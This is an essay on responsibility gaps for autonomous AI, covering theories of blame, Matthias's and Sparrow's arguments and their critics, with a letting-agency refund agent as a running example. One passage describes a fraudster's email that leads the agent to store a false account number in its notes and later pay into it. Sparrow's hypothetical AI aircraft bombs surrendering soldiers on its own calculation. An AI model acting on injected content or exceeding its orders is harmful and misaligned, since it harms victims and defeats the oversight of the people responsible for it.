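# Responsibility gaps for autonomous AI actions, and what partial AI agency changes

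## What does it mean to be responsible for what an AI system does?

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems fitting to hold someone responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. Philosophers have looked for such gaps in shipwrecks, committee votes and, increasingly, the actions of machines. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would create more and more of these gaps, because nobody controls such a machine well enough to take responsibility for what it does. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, have made this a practical question.

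A responsibility gap requires both a robust sense that somebody ought to bear responsibility for a loss and a failure to find anybody who fits. Someone who loses their roof in a storm may badly want a person to blame, but Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that nobody in the debate thinks that wish is reasonable, so the loss is not a gap.

The word "responsible" has several meanings, most of which apply in any ordinary office. Suppose a clerk in her second week at a letting agency returns a departing tenant's deposit. She copies an out-of-date account number from the agency's records, and the money goes to a stranger. Her manager, who is supposed to check every large payment, approves the whole batch unread so that he can leave early. The clerk caused the loss, but she did what any careful newcomer would have done. The manager had a duty to prevent the loss and deserves blame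 for it. The tenant will probably seek repayment from the agency.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these four senses of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. Role-responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position, like the manager's duty to check. Liability-responsibility means exposure to a legal penalty or damages. Capacity-responsibility means having ordinary powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. It is easy to overlook because every adult in the office has it.

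*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and adds moral responsibility. To be causally responsible, an actor need only be a cause of the harm, not the main cause. Something counts as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. By that test, the clerk's typing and the stale record were both causes, and so was the manager's inattention if omissions can be causes. Finding the causes therefore settles little about blame. Finding the person with the duty doesn't settle much either, because a manager who had read every line but been fooled by a skilful forgery would have had the same duty and no fault.

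A party can also be liable without being to blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer can owe compensation for its employees' civil wrongs. The agency may have to pay for the manager's negligence even if its owners ran it impeccably.

### When blame is fair

Most accounts of blame require that the person could influence what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might happen (the knowledge condition). Some lists, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), add freedom from compulsion as a third requirement. Porter and colleagues include it in the control condition, because someone acting under duress could not, in practice, have chosen otherwise.

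What a person "should have known" depends on what people had reason to expect, which changes with experience. If a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect, the person has caused it but is hardly to blame. The encyclopedia entry on computing describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, when worms were new. It spread much faster than the programmer had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but it is harder to say whether the programmer was negligent at the time. The standard for people who build and use AI agents will presumably change in the same way, as each well-known accident makes ignorance a weaker defence.

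The clerk has an excuse because she could not have known that the record was wrong. If the manager's four-year-old had pressed the button that sent the money, the child would also escape blame, because small children are not the kind of agent that can be blamed. Philosophers call this an exemption.

The distinction between excuses and exemptions goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", though the two labels come from Gary Watson. Strawson observed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, that resentment and gratitude respond to the good or ill will that other people show us. Resentment rests on a demand that they show a decent degree of regard. An excuse shows that the person met this demand despite appearances, and she can still be blamed for what she does next. An exemption shows that the demand was inappropriate. Strawson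 thought that people take an "objective" attitude towards exempt agents and see someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", a list whose last verb fits AI systems rather well.

One explanation for why children are exempt from blame is that they lack certain capacities, regardless of how anyone feels about them. Another, closer to Strawson's, is that responsibility is based on the practice of holding people responsible. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that this old dispute underlies much of the newer one about machines. An obvious objection to the practice-based view is that toddlers would not become blameworthy if most adults started blaming them. Its defenders reply that a response must be fitting, not just common. On either view, a survey showing that people blame a robot would not establish that the robot deserves it.

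### Three faces of responsibility

Watson argued in a 1996 paper that responsibility has two "faces". An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own aims or character. An agent is accountable when it is fitting to blame or sanction her, or to demand redress from her.

In *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, Luvisotto recalls Watson's example of a friend who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier and more rewarding one. Others may think the choice cowardly, and the cowardice is attributable to her. But she owes nobody an apology or compensation, and in many such cases the decision is, in Watson's phrase, "nobody's business". Accountability concerns what other people may demand of someone, so it raises a question of fairness. The control condition applies here because it seems unfair to penalise people for what they could not help.

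David Shoemaker added a third face of responsibility, answerability. An agent is answerable when it is fitting to demand her reasons for acting and she can give them. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he argues that the three are distinct conceptions of responsibility and that a theory that merges them gets hard cases wrong. *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015) gives each its own object, emotional responses and required capacities.

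| | What people assess | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Traits or commitments that the act expresses |
| Answerability | Judgement | Pride, regret | The ability to weigh reasons for an act against reasons for not doing it |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | The ability to take up, or feel with, another person's point of view |

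Shoemaker's test case is the psychopath. Suppose a psychopath swindles an elderly neighbour and enjoys it. The cruelty is his own and disdain for it is fitting, so the act is attributable to him. But suppose he also cannot see her interests as giving him any reason to hold back. Then it makes no sense to ask him why he did this instead of leaving her alone, because he could recognise nothing in favour of leaving her alone. Anger at him is also misplaced, at least when it is meant to make him appreciate what he has done. On Shoemaker's account, he is answerable only in a thin sense and is not accountable.

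An agent can also have one face of responsibility without another in other ways. Talbert (2016), reviewing *Responsibility from the Margins*, reports Shoemaker's suggestion that some autistic adults are answerable without being accountable, since they can compare reasons but have difficulty with empathy. That claim about autistic people is contentious, but even if it is wrong, an agent might weigh reasons competently and still be the wrong sort of target for blame. Shoemaker also thinks that some people with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable without being fully answerable, so the three faces have no fixed order in which each requires the one before it. Porter and colleagues partly disagree, because they make attributability a precondition of accountability. But by "attributable" they mean that the agent voluntarily authored the act, whether or not the act revealed the agent's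 character.

Talbert doubts that anger has to do as much as Shoemaker requires. People blame the dead, and they blame hardened gangsters from whom they expect no remorse. Perhaps some blame is fitting because an intelligent being has treated someone with unjustifiable cruelty, even if that being cannot take part in a moral conversation. If so, an agent that does not understand blame could still be a fitting target of it.

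Angela Smith rejects the whole division, arguing in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her account, to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. That demand makes sense only if the thing reflects the person's judgement about reasons, which is why it makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height. People can still be responsible for attitudes and oversights they never chose, so Smith's account does not include the usual requirement of control.

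Much of the exchange between Shoemaker and Smith concerns a fictional couple, George and Martha. In one story, George ignores Martha's hints every year and buys her carnations, which she dislikes, until she gives up in quiet disappointment. In another, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker considers George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith replies that George is answerable in both, and that the only difference is that he did something much worse in the second. If Martha lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so her anger cannot determine which kind of responsibility he has.

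Smith seems right about George. But George has all the capacities of a normal adult in both stories, so his case doesn't settle how to judge an agent who has only some of them. This matters a good deal for AI. On Shoemaker's view, an agent that could give and weigh reasons might still not be an appropriate target for anger or sanction. On Smith's view, if it makes sense to demand justification from an agent, that agent is already open to moral criticism when it does wrong, though how severe the criticism should be is a separate question.

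### Agents, and the people around them

A minimal agent has goals and acts on them, as a dog does when it steals a sausage. A moral agent can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich uses this distinction to define a responsibility gap. On his definition, a gap occurs when a merely minimal agent does something for which no one is responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. This excludes floods and landslides, which have no goals. Da Silva thinks the definition may be the first to offer both necessary and sufficient conditions.

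Having goals, and even endorsing them wholeheartedly, may not be enough for moral agency. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to rule as his father did. He imprisons and tortures his subjects and is content to be the kind of man who does so. Wolf argues that blaming him may be unfair because his upbringing has left him unable to see that any of this is wrong. Writers closer to Smith's view disagree. They think JoJo's contempt for his victims is his own and that it is fair to blame him for it.

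Porter and colleagues argue that today's AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because they think these systems lack consciousness or understanding. However, a system could have partial agency, meaning that it meets some of the conditions of responsible agency but not all of them. For example, a system that was answerable but not accountable would have partial agency.

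An AI system's developer trains the model, the operator deploys it in a service, and the user gives it a task. One company can fill two or all three of these roles. Writing on ships, cars and hospitals often uses "operator" to mean the person at the controls, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car.

Suppose the letting agency now uses an AI agent to return deposits. A laboratory trained the underlying model, a software firm built it into a bookkeeping service, and the clerk types an instruction to pay the tenant back. If the agent pays the wrong account, the causes are no harder to list in outline than before, and the tenant still wants the money, but it is harder to decide who is to blame. The laboratory shaped how the model behaves in general but knows nothing about this tenant. The software firm decided which accounts the agent could reach and what checks would apply. The clerk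 knows the tenant but knows very little about how the model chooses an account number. Any of them may have been careless, as the manager was. But each may also have taken reasonable care, and none may have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame for the payment.

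## Why might a learning system leave nobody to blame?

Blameless accidents are as old as machinery, and the misdirected deposit may be one of them. What worried Matthias was that neither ordinary morality nor the law had a good way of dealing with those that learning machines would cause. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
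2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control while the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while in use, in response to surroundings that its maker did not choose.
4. Neither maker nor operator can therefore predict or check what it will do in a particular case.
5. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine has more information than its supervisor, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
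6. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be responsible.
7. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

Matthias concludes that society faces a widening responsibility gap that traditional ideas about responsibility cannot close. The argument mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as the same thing. This makes it sound more alarming than necessary, because an employer can owe compensation without being to blame.

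### How control passes from maker to operator

An operating manual describes what a machine will do in normal use and how it will respond to each control. Anyone who has the manual can predict what the machine will do and use it for her own purposes, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. By switching the machine on, she accepts responsibility for the consequences as long as it behaves as described. If it does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer, because she never controlled that behaviour.

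Common knowledge can serve as a product's manual. Everybody knows that a candle burns, so a man who burns his house down with one is solely responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm hides the ground, so the vehicle drops into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society covers the loss through taxes or insurance, as it does many others.

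The vehicle could instead run a program that learns. It would film each stretch of ground it crossed, store the pictures with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and steer away from ground that looked difficult. If this vehicle also fell into a hole, the technician would have given no command that sent it there. The programmer could say that the algorithm was sensible, that she implemented it correctly, and that the decision that led to the fall depended on pictures the vehicle collected after landing.

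In both stories a vehicle is in a hole and nobody is to blame, but Matthias treats only the learning vehicle as an example of the new problem. The difference must be that with the learning vehicle, people would still have good reason to look for a responsible person. Matthias says little about why they would.

### How programmers lose control

Someone who writes an ordinary program enters every instruction and can find and fix any mistake. Matthias goes through the main AI techniques to show how little of this control programmers keep when they use them.

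| Technique | What the programmer still controls | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | Every instruction | Nothing |
| Expert systems, which reason from explicit facts and rules | The facts and rules, which she can read and correct | The order in which the program works through them |
| Neural networks | The structure of the network, its inputs and outputs, and the training examples | A readable list of what the network has learned |
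| Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error | The measure of success | The line between training and use, and so a finished version to check |
| Genetic programming, in which programs compete and the winners "breed" | The conditions for survival | Authorship of the program itself |
| Autonomous agents | The agent's purpose | A view of what it is doing, and often the chance to step in |

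Matthias wrote that people can infer what a neural network has learned only from its behaviour, just as teachers set exams because they cannot look inside their pupils' heads. Researchers can now directly read some of what a network has learned, but nobody can go through a large model as a programmer would a list of instructions.

Reinforcement learning matters most to the argument. Suppose a ninety-floor office tower has sixteen elevators. When a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor, the control system learns to leave idle elevators waiting there, and when the conference ends, it has to unlearn this. It can learn and unlearn only by trying different arrangements, some of which will be worse than the one it had before. A programmer who forbade every bad arrangement would also stop the system from finding good ones, so she has to permit mistakes in advance. Such systems will therefore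 make errors, as living things do, and an error need not mean that somebody did the job badly.

Suppose an elevator of this kind leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The building's managers never told the elevator to stay away, and no manual could have warned them that it would do so that afternoon. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually settle on the shortest overall waiting time, but nobody could use the proof to predict one executive's wait on one day. The settings that kept the elevator away came from the traffic in that building. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for that wait.

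### Weapons that choose their targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about war crimes, where the stakes are higher than in a missed meeting, and draws a more drastic conclusion.

Sparrow describes an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has identified them correctly. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

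The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. More importantly for Sparrow, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

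Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would for artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon picks its own targets. The officer's orders influence what the weapon does but don't determine it, so she could be punished for decisions she did not control.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that being morally responsible means being a proper target of punishment, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. An army could destroy the machine, but it is hard to imagine the machine suffering in a way that would trouble anyone if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of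 building it.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can properly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He argues that armies owe this to their enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, whereas Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines.

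Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but armies would be under pressure to drop the requirement because combat is fast and radio links are weak. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a display in which software has already sorted friends from enemies.

Sparrow's argument depends on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This principle seems too strong, since someone who hires a contract killer is to blame for the murder even though the killer acts freely. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

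Sparrow draws a parallel with child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from the same example. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out, and so are his adult lieutenants. Similarly, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner is almost competent.

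Simpson and Müller accept that a child's partial autonomy can sometimes leave a gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. People who deploy an autonomous weapon, or an AI agent with access to a bank account, differ from those parents because they have done something rather like arming a child and sending him out.

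### Is it enough to foresee the type of harm?

A manufacturer that cannot predict how one elevator will behave on a given afternoon may still know how often its elevators go wrong. Matthias dismisses this reply in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that figure does not rule out errors and so does not help decide who is responsible.

But blame does not usually require a guarantee, or any idea of who the victim will be. Suppose the bookkeeping service handles 200,000 refunds a year, and the software firm knows that its agent sends about one in 10,000 to the wrong account. The firm can expect to lose about twenty deposits a year, though it cannot tell whose. If checking the name on each account would cut this to two, for a few pence per payment, and the firm doesn't do it, the firm is to blame for running a careless service. This is so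 even though no tenant can show that hers was one of the eighteen payments the check would have saved.

Foreseeing a type of harm can meet the knowledge condition, but whether someone is also at fault depends on whether the risk was worth running, who had to bear it and how difficult or expensive it would have been to reduce. Anyone who builds a motorway can predict that people will die on it, but a careful builder is not to blame for those deaths.

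Another of Matthias's examples supports this. A program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas that have no pathologist will sometimes be wrong. Its programmer designed it to raise false alarms much more often than it misses a cancer, which Matthias calls the correct decision. The programmer could not know which patients would get a false alarm, but controlled which kind of mistake would be common. A programmer who had made missed cancers common instead, for no good reason, would surely have been to blame for them.

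Matthias also concedes, in a separate footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a risky type of elevator if the manual did not warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Asking who is responsible for the sale is different from asking who is responsible for one executive's half-hour on the 34th floor, but it covers much of what she would want to know. If the manual included a warning, the building's managers knowingly accepted the risk. Sparrow treats an army that buys a weapon with a known flaw in the same way.

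The remaining difficulty is how broadly to describe the harm. Matthias imagines a robot dog, a more advanced version of a toy that Sony sold, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Even if nobody could have foreseen the galloping, the manufacturer could have seen that a robot which changes the way it moves might hurt a child in a small apartment. Every harm is foreseeable if the description is broad enough ("something will go wrong"), and none is if it is narrow enough. A fair description is probably one the manufacturer could have acted on, for example by limiting the robot's speed.

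### Models that stop learning at release

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning in use. Most large language models do not, at least in his sense. Once a developer releases a version, its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, typically stay the same until the next version. Training and use are therefore separate, unlike in the elevators, where reinforcement learning continued during use. The developer can test a version before releasing it, and after an accident an investigator can test the same model repeatedly in the same situation.

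An agent's behaviour can still change a lot while its weights stay the same. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI agent as a wrapper around a language model that somebody else provides. The wrapper gives the model its task and receives back text and instructions for using tools, which it can approve or reject. The tools may also be independent services. Many agents also keep notes from earlier tasks.

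Suppose a fraudster emails the letting agency, posing as the tenant, and the agent saves a new account number in its notes. A month later it pays the deposit into that account. The model's weights haven't changed, but the payment depended on a message that nobody at the laboratory, the software firm or the agency read. Matthias was right that control passes from the programmer to the machine's surroundings, although here that happens without further training. Time can have a similar effect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a paper from 2025, notes that people may come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that the AI or the world around it may then change.

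*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to today's agents on the ground that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over them. But hardly anyone has complete control over what they are responsible for, whether it is a dog or a letting agency. Responsibility depends on whether somebody had enough control, and several parties to a system like this might have. The software firm, for example, let the agent act on incoming email when it could have required a telephone call before any change of account number. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* also focuses on the wrapper, which it treats as a stand-in for its designer's intentions. It says the wrapper should reject false results from a tool, though this is hard to build if the results are convincing.

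Fixed weights therefore make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have tested the system, although they do not make every action predictable.

### Accidents and indirect blame

Some philosophers think the search for a responsibility gap is a mistake. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a responsibility gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and yet "no human being can be blamed for it". They argue that no case meets both conditions.

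Blame is not always fitting. If a careful, sober driver has an accident because the sun was in her eyes, she is not to blame, however terrible the result, and nobody thinks this leaves a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people who see a gap have often concluded too quickly that somebody must be to blame because something terrible happened.

In other cases someone is to blame for an earlier act. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he could have prevented the crash while he was still sober. The earlier fault can also be another person's. Someone who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash, whoever is driving. A self-driving car has no human operator, but it has designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators, any of whom may have been negligent. Anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong on their behalf is also to blame for setting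 it up, including a company that hopes to avoid blame by using one.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had already given these two replies in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argued that the real danger is a control gap, a mismatch between what a machine can cause and the morally guided control that such power requires.

The 2024 paper also argues that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. A gap is defined as a case where blame is fitting but impossible to assign. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to assign it, which contradicts the definition.

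This argument seems too quick. It is always possible to blame someone, and people often blame the innocent. Those who believe in gaps mean only that nobody *deserves* the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that blame is never fitting without a deserving target, but then their definition rules out gaps from the start. One can also say without contradiction that blame *seems* fitting although nobody deserves it.

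Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why blame seems fitting. Himmelreich's definition of a gap compares the machine with a human, and Sparrow points out that a human pilot would face charges. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison the "anthropomorphic mistake". If the machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison than an adult. When the manager's four-year-old sends the deposit to a stranger, people ask who left the computer on, without concluding that the child's share of the blame must have gone somewhere.

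Cases with some fault but not much are less clear. Suppose a dozen engineers each make a slip too small to get anyone dismissed, and together the slips cause a death. There is some blame to assign, but far less than seems fitting for a death. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that a gap could come in degrees like this, though their definition is all-or-nothing. They could fairly answer that the severity of a harm is a poor guide to the amount of blame, since the sober driver may have killed someone too. That is a good answer for a single accident, but if a company can expect the same accident several times a year, somebody has to decide how many are acceptable.

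### How reliable does a system have to be?

Engineers already make such decisions about bridges, and Simpson and Müller use them to separate accidents from faults. A bridge has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it ought to be. It might have to last 100 years, survive temperatures from −20 to +50 degrees and an earthquake of magnitude 5, and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

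For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether anything is wrong. Simpson and Müller's example is Mefloquine, an anti-malarial drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose the standard is that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate. If a patient named Andy does, his case alone doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. The company may owe him compensation, since it knew that its product would harm some people, but it isn't to blame if the drug is still worth selling. An AI agent that misdirects one payment in 10,000 is like the drug in this respect.

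Simpson and Müller accept that this leaves harms for which nobody is blameworthy, even in war. They think it might be permissible to use robots that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants, provided the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army does, and at as little risk as the technology allows.

How the risk is distributed matters as well as the total. Simpson and Müller borrow a case from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death. They compare Lenman's policies E and F with two of their own.

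| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but does so by putting a million people at five times their original risk. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that weapons that are accurate enough would resemble G. Policy H would be fairer, but is not available, because robots remove the risk to one side's soldiers and leave some risk to the other side's civilians. A refund service would resemble F if it made fewer mistakes overall but misdirected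 more payments owed to tenants with foreign names than the old system did.

One objection is that the builders of AI agents, unlike bridge-builders, have no agreed standard of care. Bridge engineers can learn from a long history of collapses, and they can list the conditions a bridge will face. It is much harder to list the conditions for an agent that accepts instructions in ordinary language and reads whatever it is sent.

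Simpson and Müller give public authorities the duty of setting the tolerance level, which means weighing the value of the system against the cost of making it safer and the harm it may do. If the authorities fail to regulate, they are to blame for the resulting deaths. If they set too lax a standard, an engineer who meets it in good faith may be excused, and the responsibility is public.

This reply works if the authorities could have known what to require. With a new technology, they may be as ignorant as everyone else, like the programmer of the early computer worm. For a time, the technology may cause harms that a better-informed society would have prevented, though nobody was at fault for not knowing how. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably call these harms accidents. They are still the closest thing to a real responsibility gap that remains after the objections, and they should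 become rarer as people gain experience with the technology.

### Are some gaps worth having?

According to Champagne, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots sometimes create responsibility gaps but does not see this as a problem. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some of these gaps are desirable.

Danaher is concerned with tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one serious obligation or value to another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Even a doctor who chose as well as anyone could may have felt she had wronged the patient she turned away. Danaher takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that such conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. If you believe you married on a Friday and learn it was a Saturday, you drop the belief entirely. But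 if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and you choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York.

People can deny that a choice is tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Danaher thinks each response has drawbacks. Denial requires self-deception. Handing the choice over can shift the distress to others, such as the content moderators who look at traumatic material for social media companies. Accepting responsibility exposes people to excessive guilt and blame. A machine, however, can make the choice without suffering over it. This relieves the people who hand it over only if they accept a responsibility gap and don't bear the blame for each result as if they had chosen it themselves.

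The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. Hospital managers would be responsible if they allocated treatments themselves, so he argues that they are still responsible if they let a machine do it. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is tragic. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may sensibly go to an arbitrator so that the division is no longer theirs to make. Danaher also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice in the first place.

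But if blaming the doctor for the choice was already unfair, then blame was not fitting, and there is no gap on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition. Danaher's reason for sparing the doctor is a good one, but it would apply even without a machine. Someone must also decide how much weight the machine gives to a patient's age or chance of survival, and that is a tragic choice too. Danaher concedes that writing such priorities into software can make them harder to ignore, and suggests that designers could leave the weighing obscure, as it often is in a human mind. This might comfort the designers, but it would not help the families, who want to know why their relative did not get the ventilator.

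The case for welcoming responsibility gaps is narrow. Danaher would delegate only tragic choices, only to reliable machines and only after open discussion, partly because companies might otherwise use the argument to avoid responsibility for ordinary failures. He suggests social insurance funds to compensate people whom a delegated choice harms unexpectedly. His argument does not apply to an agent's mistake in copying an account number, which involves no tragic choice.

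### Replacing the concept

After two decades of dispute over whether responsibility gaps exist, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* that the trouble lies in the concept. He proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which are difficulties in identifying who is to blame, and "control misalignments", which are faults in the way control is distributed.

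The letting agency could have either problem without the other. If nobody kept a record of what the agent read before it paid the wrong account, the tenant cannot find out whether the laboratory or the software firm was careless. The remedy is to keep better records. Even with perfect records, the system has a fault if the agent can change an account number and release the money before anyone who knows the tenant has looked at the payment, whether or not a deposit has yet gone to the wrong account.

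This is more useful to someone designing a system than a debate about whether blame can exist without anyone to bear it. But neither of Veluwenkamp's concepts covers the tenant who loses her money even though everyone took care and had the right amount of control, and the records show exactly what happened. She has nobody to blame, but she may still reasonably think that somebody owes her an explanation or her deposit.

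## What four kinds of responsibility can go missing?

Even if nobody is to blame for the tenant's lost deposit, the letting agency ought to be able to tell her what happened and why it let a machine make the payment. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four connected problems, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong. In a moral accountability gap, people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of decisions made with public power. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use AI do not see their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to meet it.

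Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think learning machines are only part of the cause of responsibility gaps. A large organisation that runs fairly simple software can create them too.

### A crash that nobody could predict

Suppose a car crashes while a computer is doing part of the driving. Many parties may have contributed: the driver, the manufacturer of the driving system, the supplier of its digital parts and perhaps a separate supplier of the machine learning. Other drivers provided data. One public agency set standards for the car, another regulates the traffic and a third licensed the driver. Better conduct at some point would have avoided the crash, but no single party could have predicted or prevented it, so each has a good excuse.

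The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this difficulty in 1980 as the "problem of many hands", and Mark Bovens, who studies public administration, later took it up. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it may be impossible to single out anyone who deserves blame for the result. This can happen without computers, for example when a ministry loses a pension application. If six officials each made a reasonable decision and the application was still lost, there may be a culpability gap. If one official threw it away, that official is to blame, even if the pensioner has no evidence of who it was.

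Learning systems make the old problem worse because they are opaque and may change with new data, so a regulator who understood the car last year may not understand it now.

The crash in this example is supposed to be avoidable, although nobody could have prevented it alone. So the parties must have been able to prevent it together, for instance by assigning someone to test how all the parts worked in combination. If the manufacturer or the standards agency should have arranged this, one of them is to blame and there is no gap. If neither could have known the testing was needed, the crash is hard to tell from an ordinary accident.

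Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. An excuse is only good if the person took reasonable care, so accepting good excuses should not reward carelessness. But when many parties and an opaque component are involved, a bad excuse can look much like a good one. Victims may also be less likely to receive compensation. And people who repeatedly find no one who deserves their anger may come to doubt that anyone can put wrongs right.

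In a 2016 paper, Danaher called a related problem the "retribution gap". When a machine does serious harm, people want someone to suffer for it, but the machine is not a fitting target of punishment and its makers and users may not deserve any. Compensation does not fill this gap, because people who want a culprit punished do not usually want money instead. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, note that people whose wish for punishment is frustrated may look for a scapegoat, who in the letting agency might well be the clerk.

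Wanting to punish someone does not make punishment fitting. A pure accident, such as a storm taking the roof off a house, can therefore leave a retribution gap without a culpability gap. Courts and employers have to deal with the wish to punish even when it is unreasonable. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) raises a similar question about anger at the machine itself, observing that most people can see it is silly to be angry with a car for breaking down, but that it is less obvious what to think about anger at an AI system.

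### A diagnosis that the doctor cannot explain

Most requests for an explanation have little to do with blame. Friends ask each other why they were late or why they took up the guitar. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for the duty to answer at least some of these questions. The legal philosopher John Gardner calls it "basic responsibility" and regards it as central to being a reflective person in society. Although hardly anyone wants to be at fault, people generally want to be able to answer for themselves.

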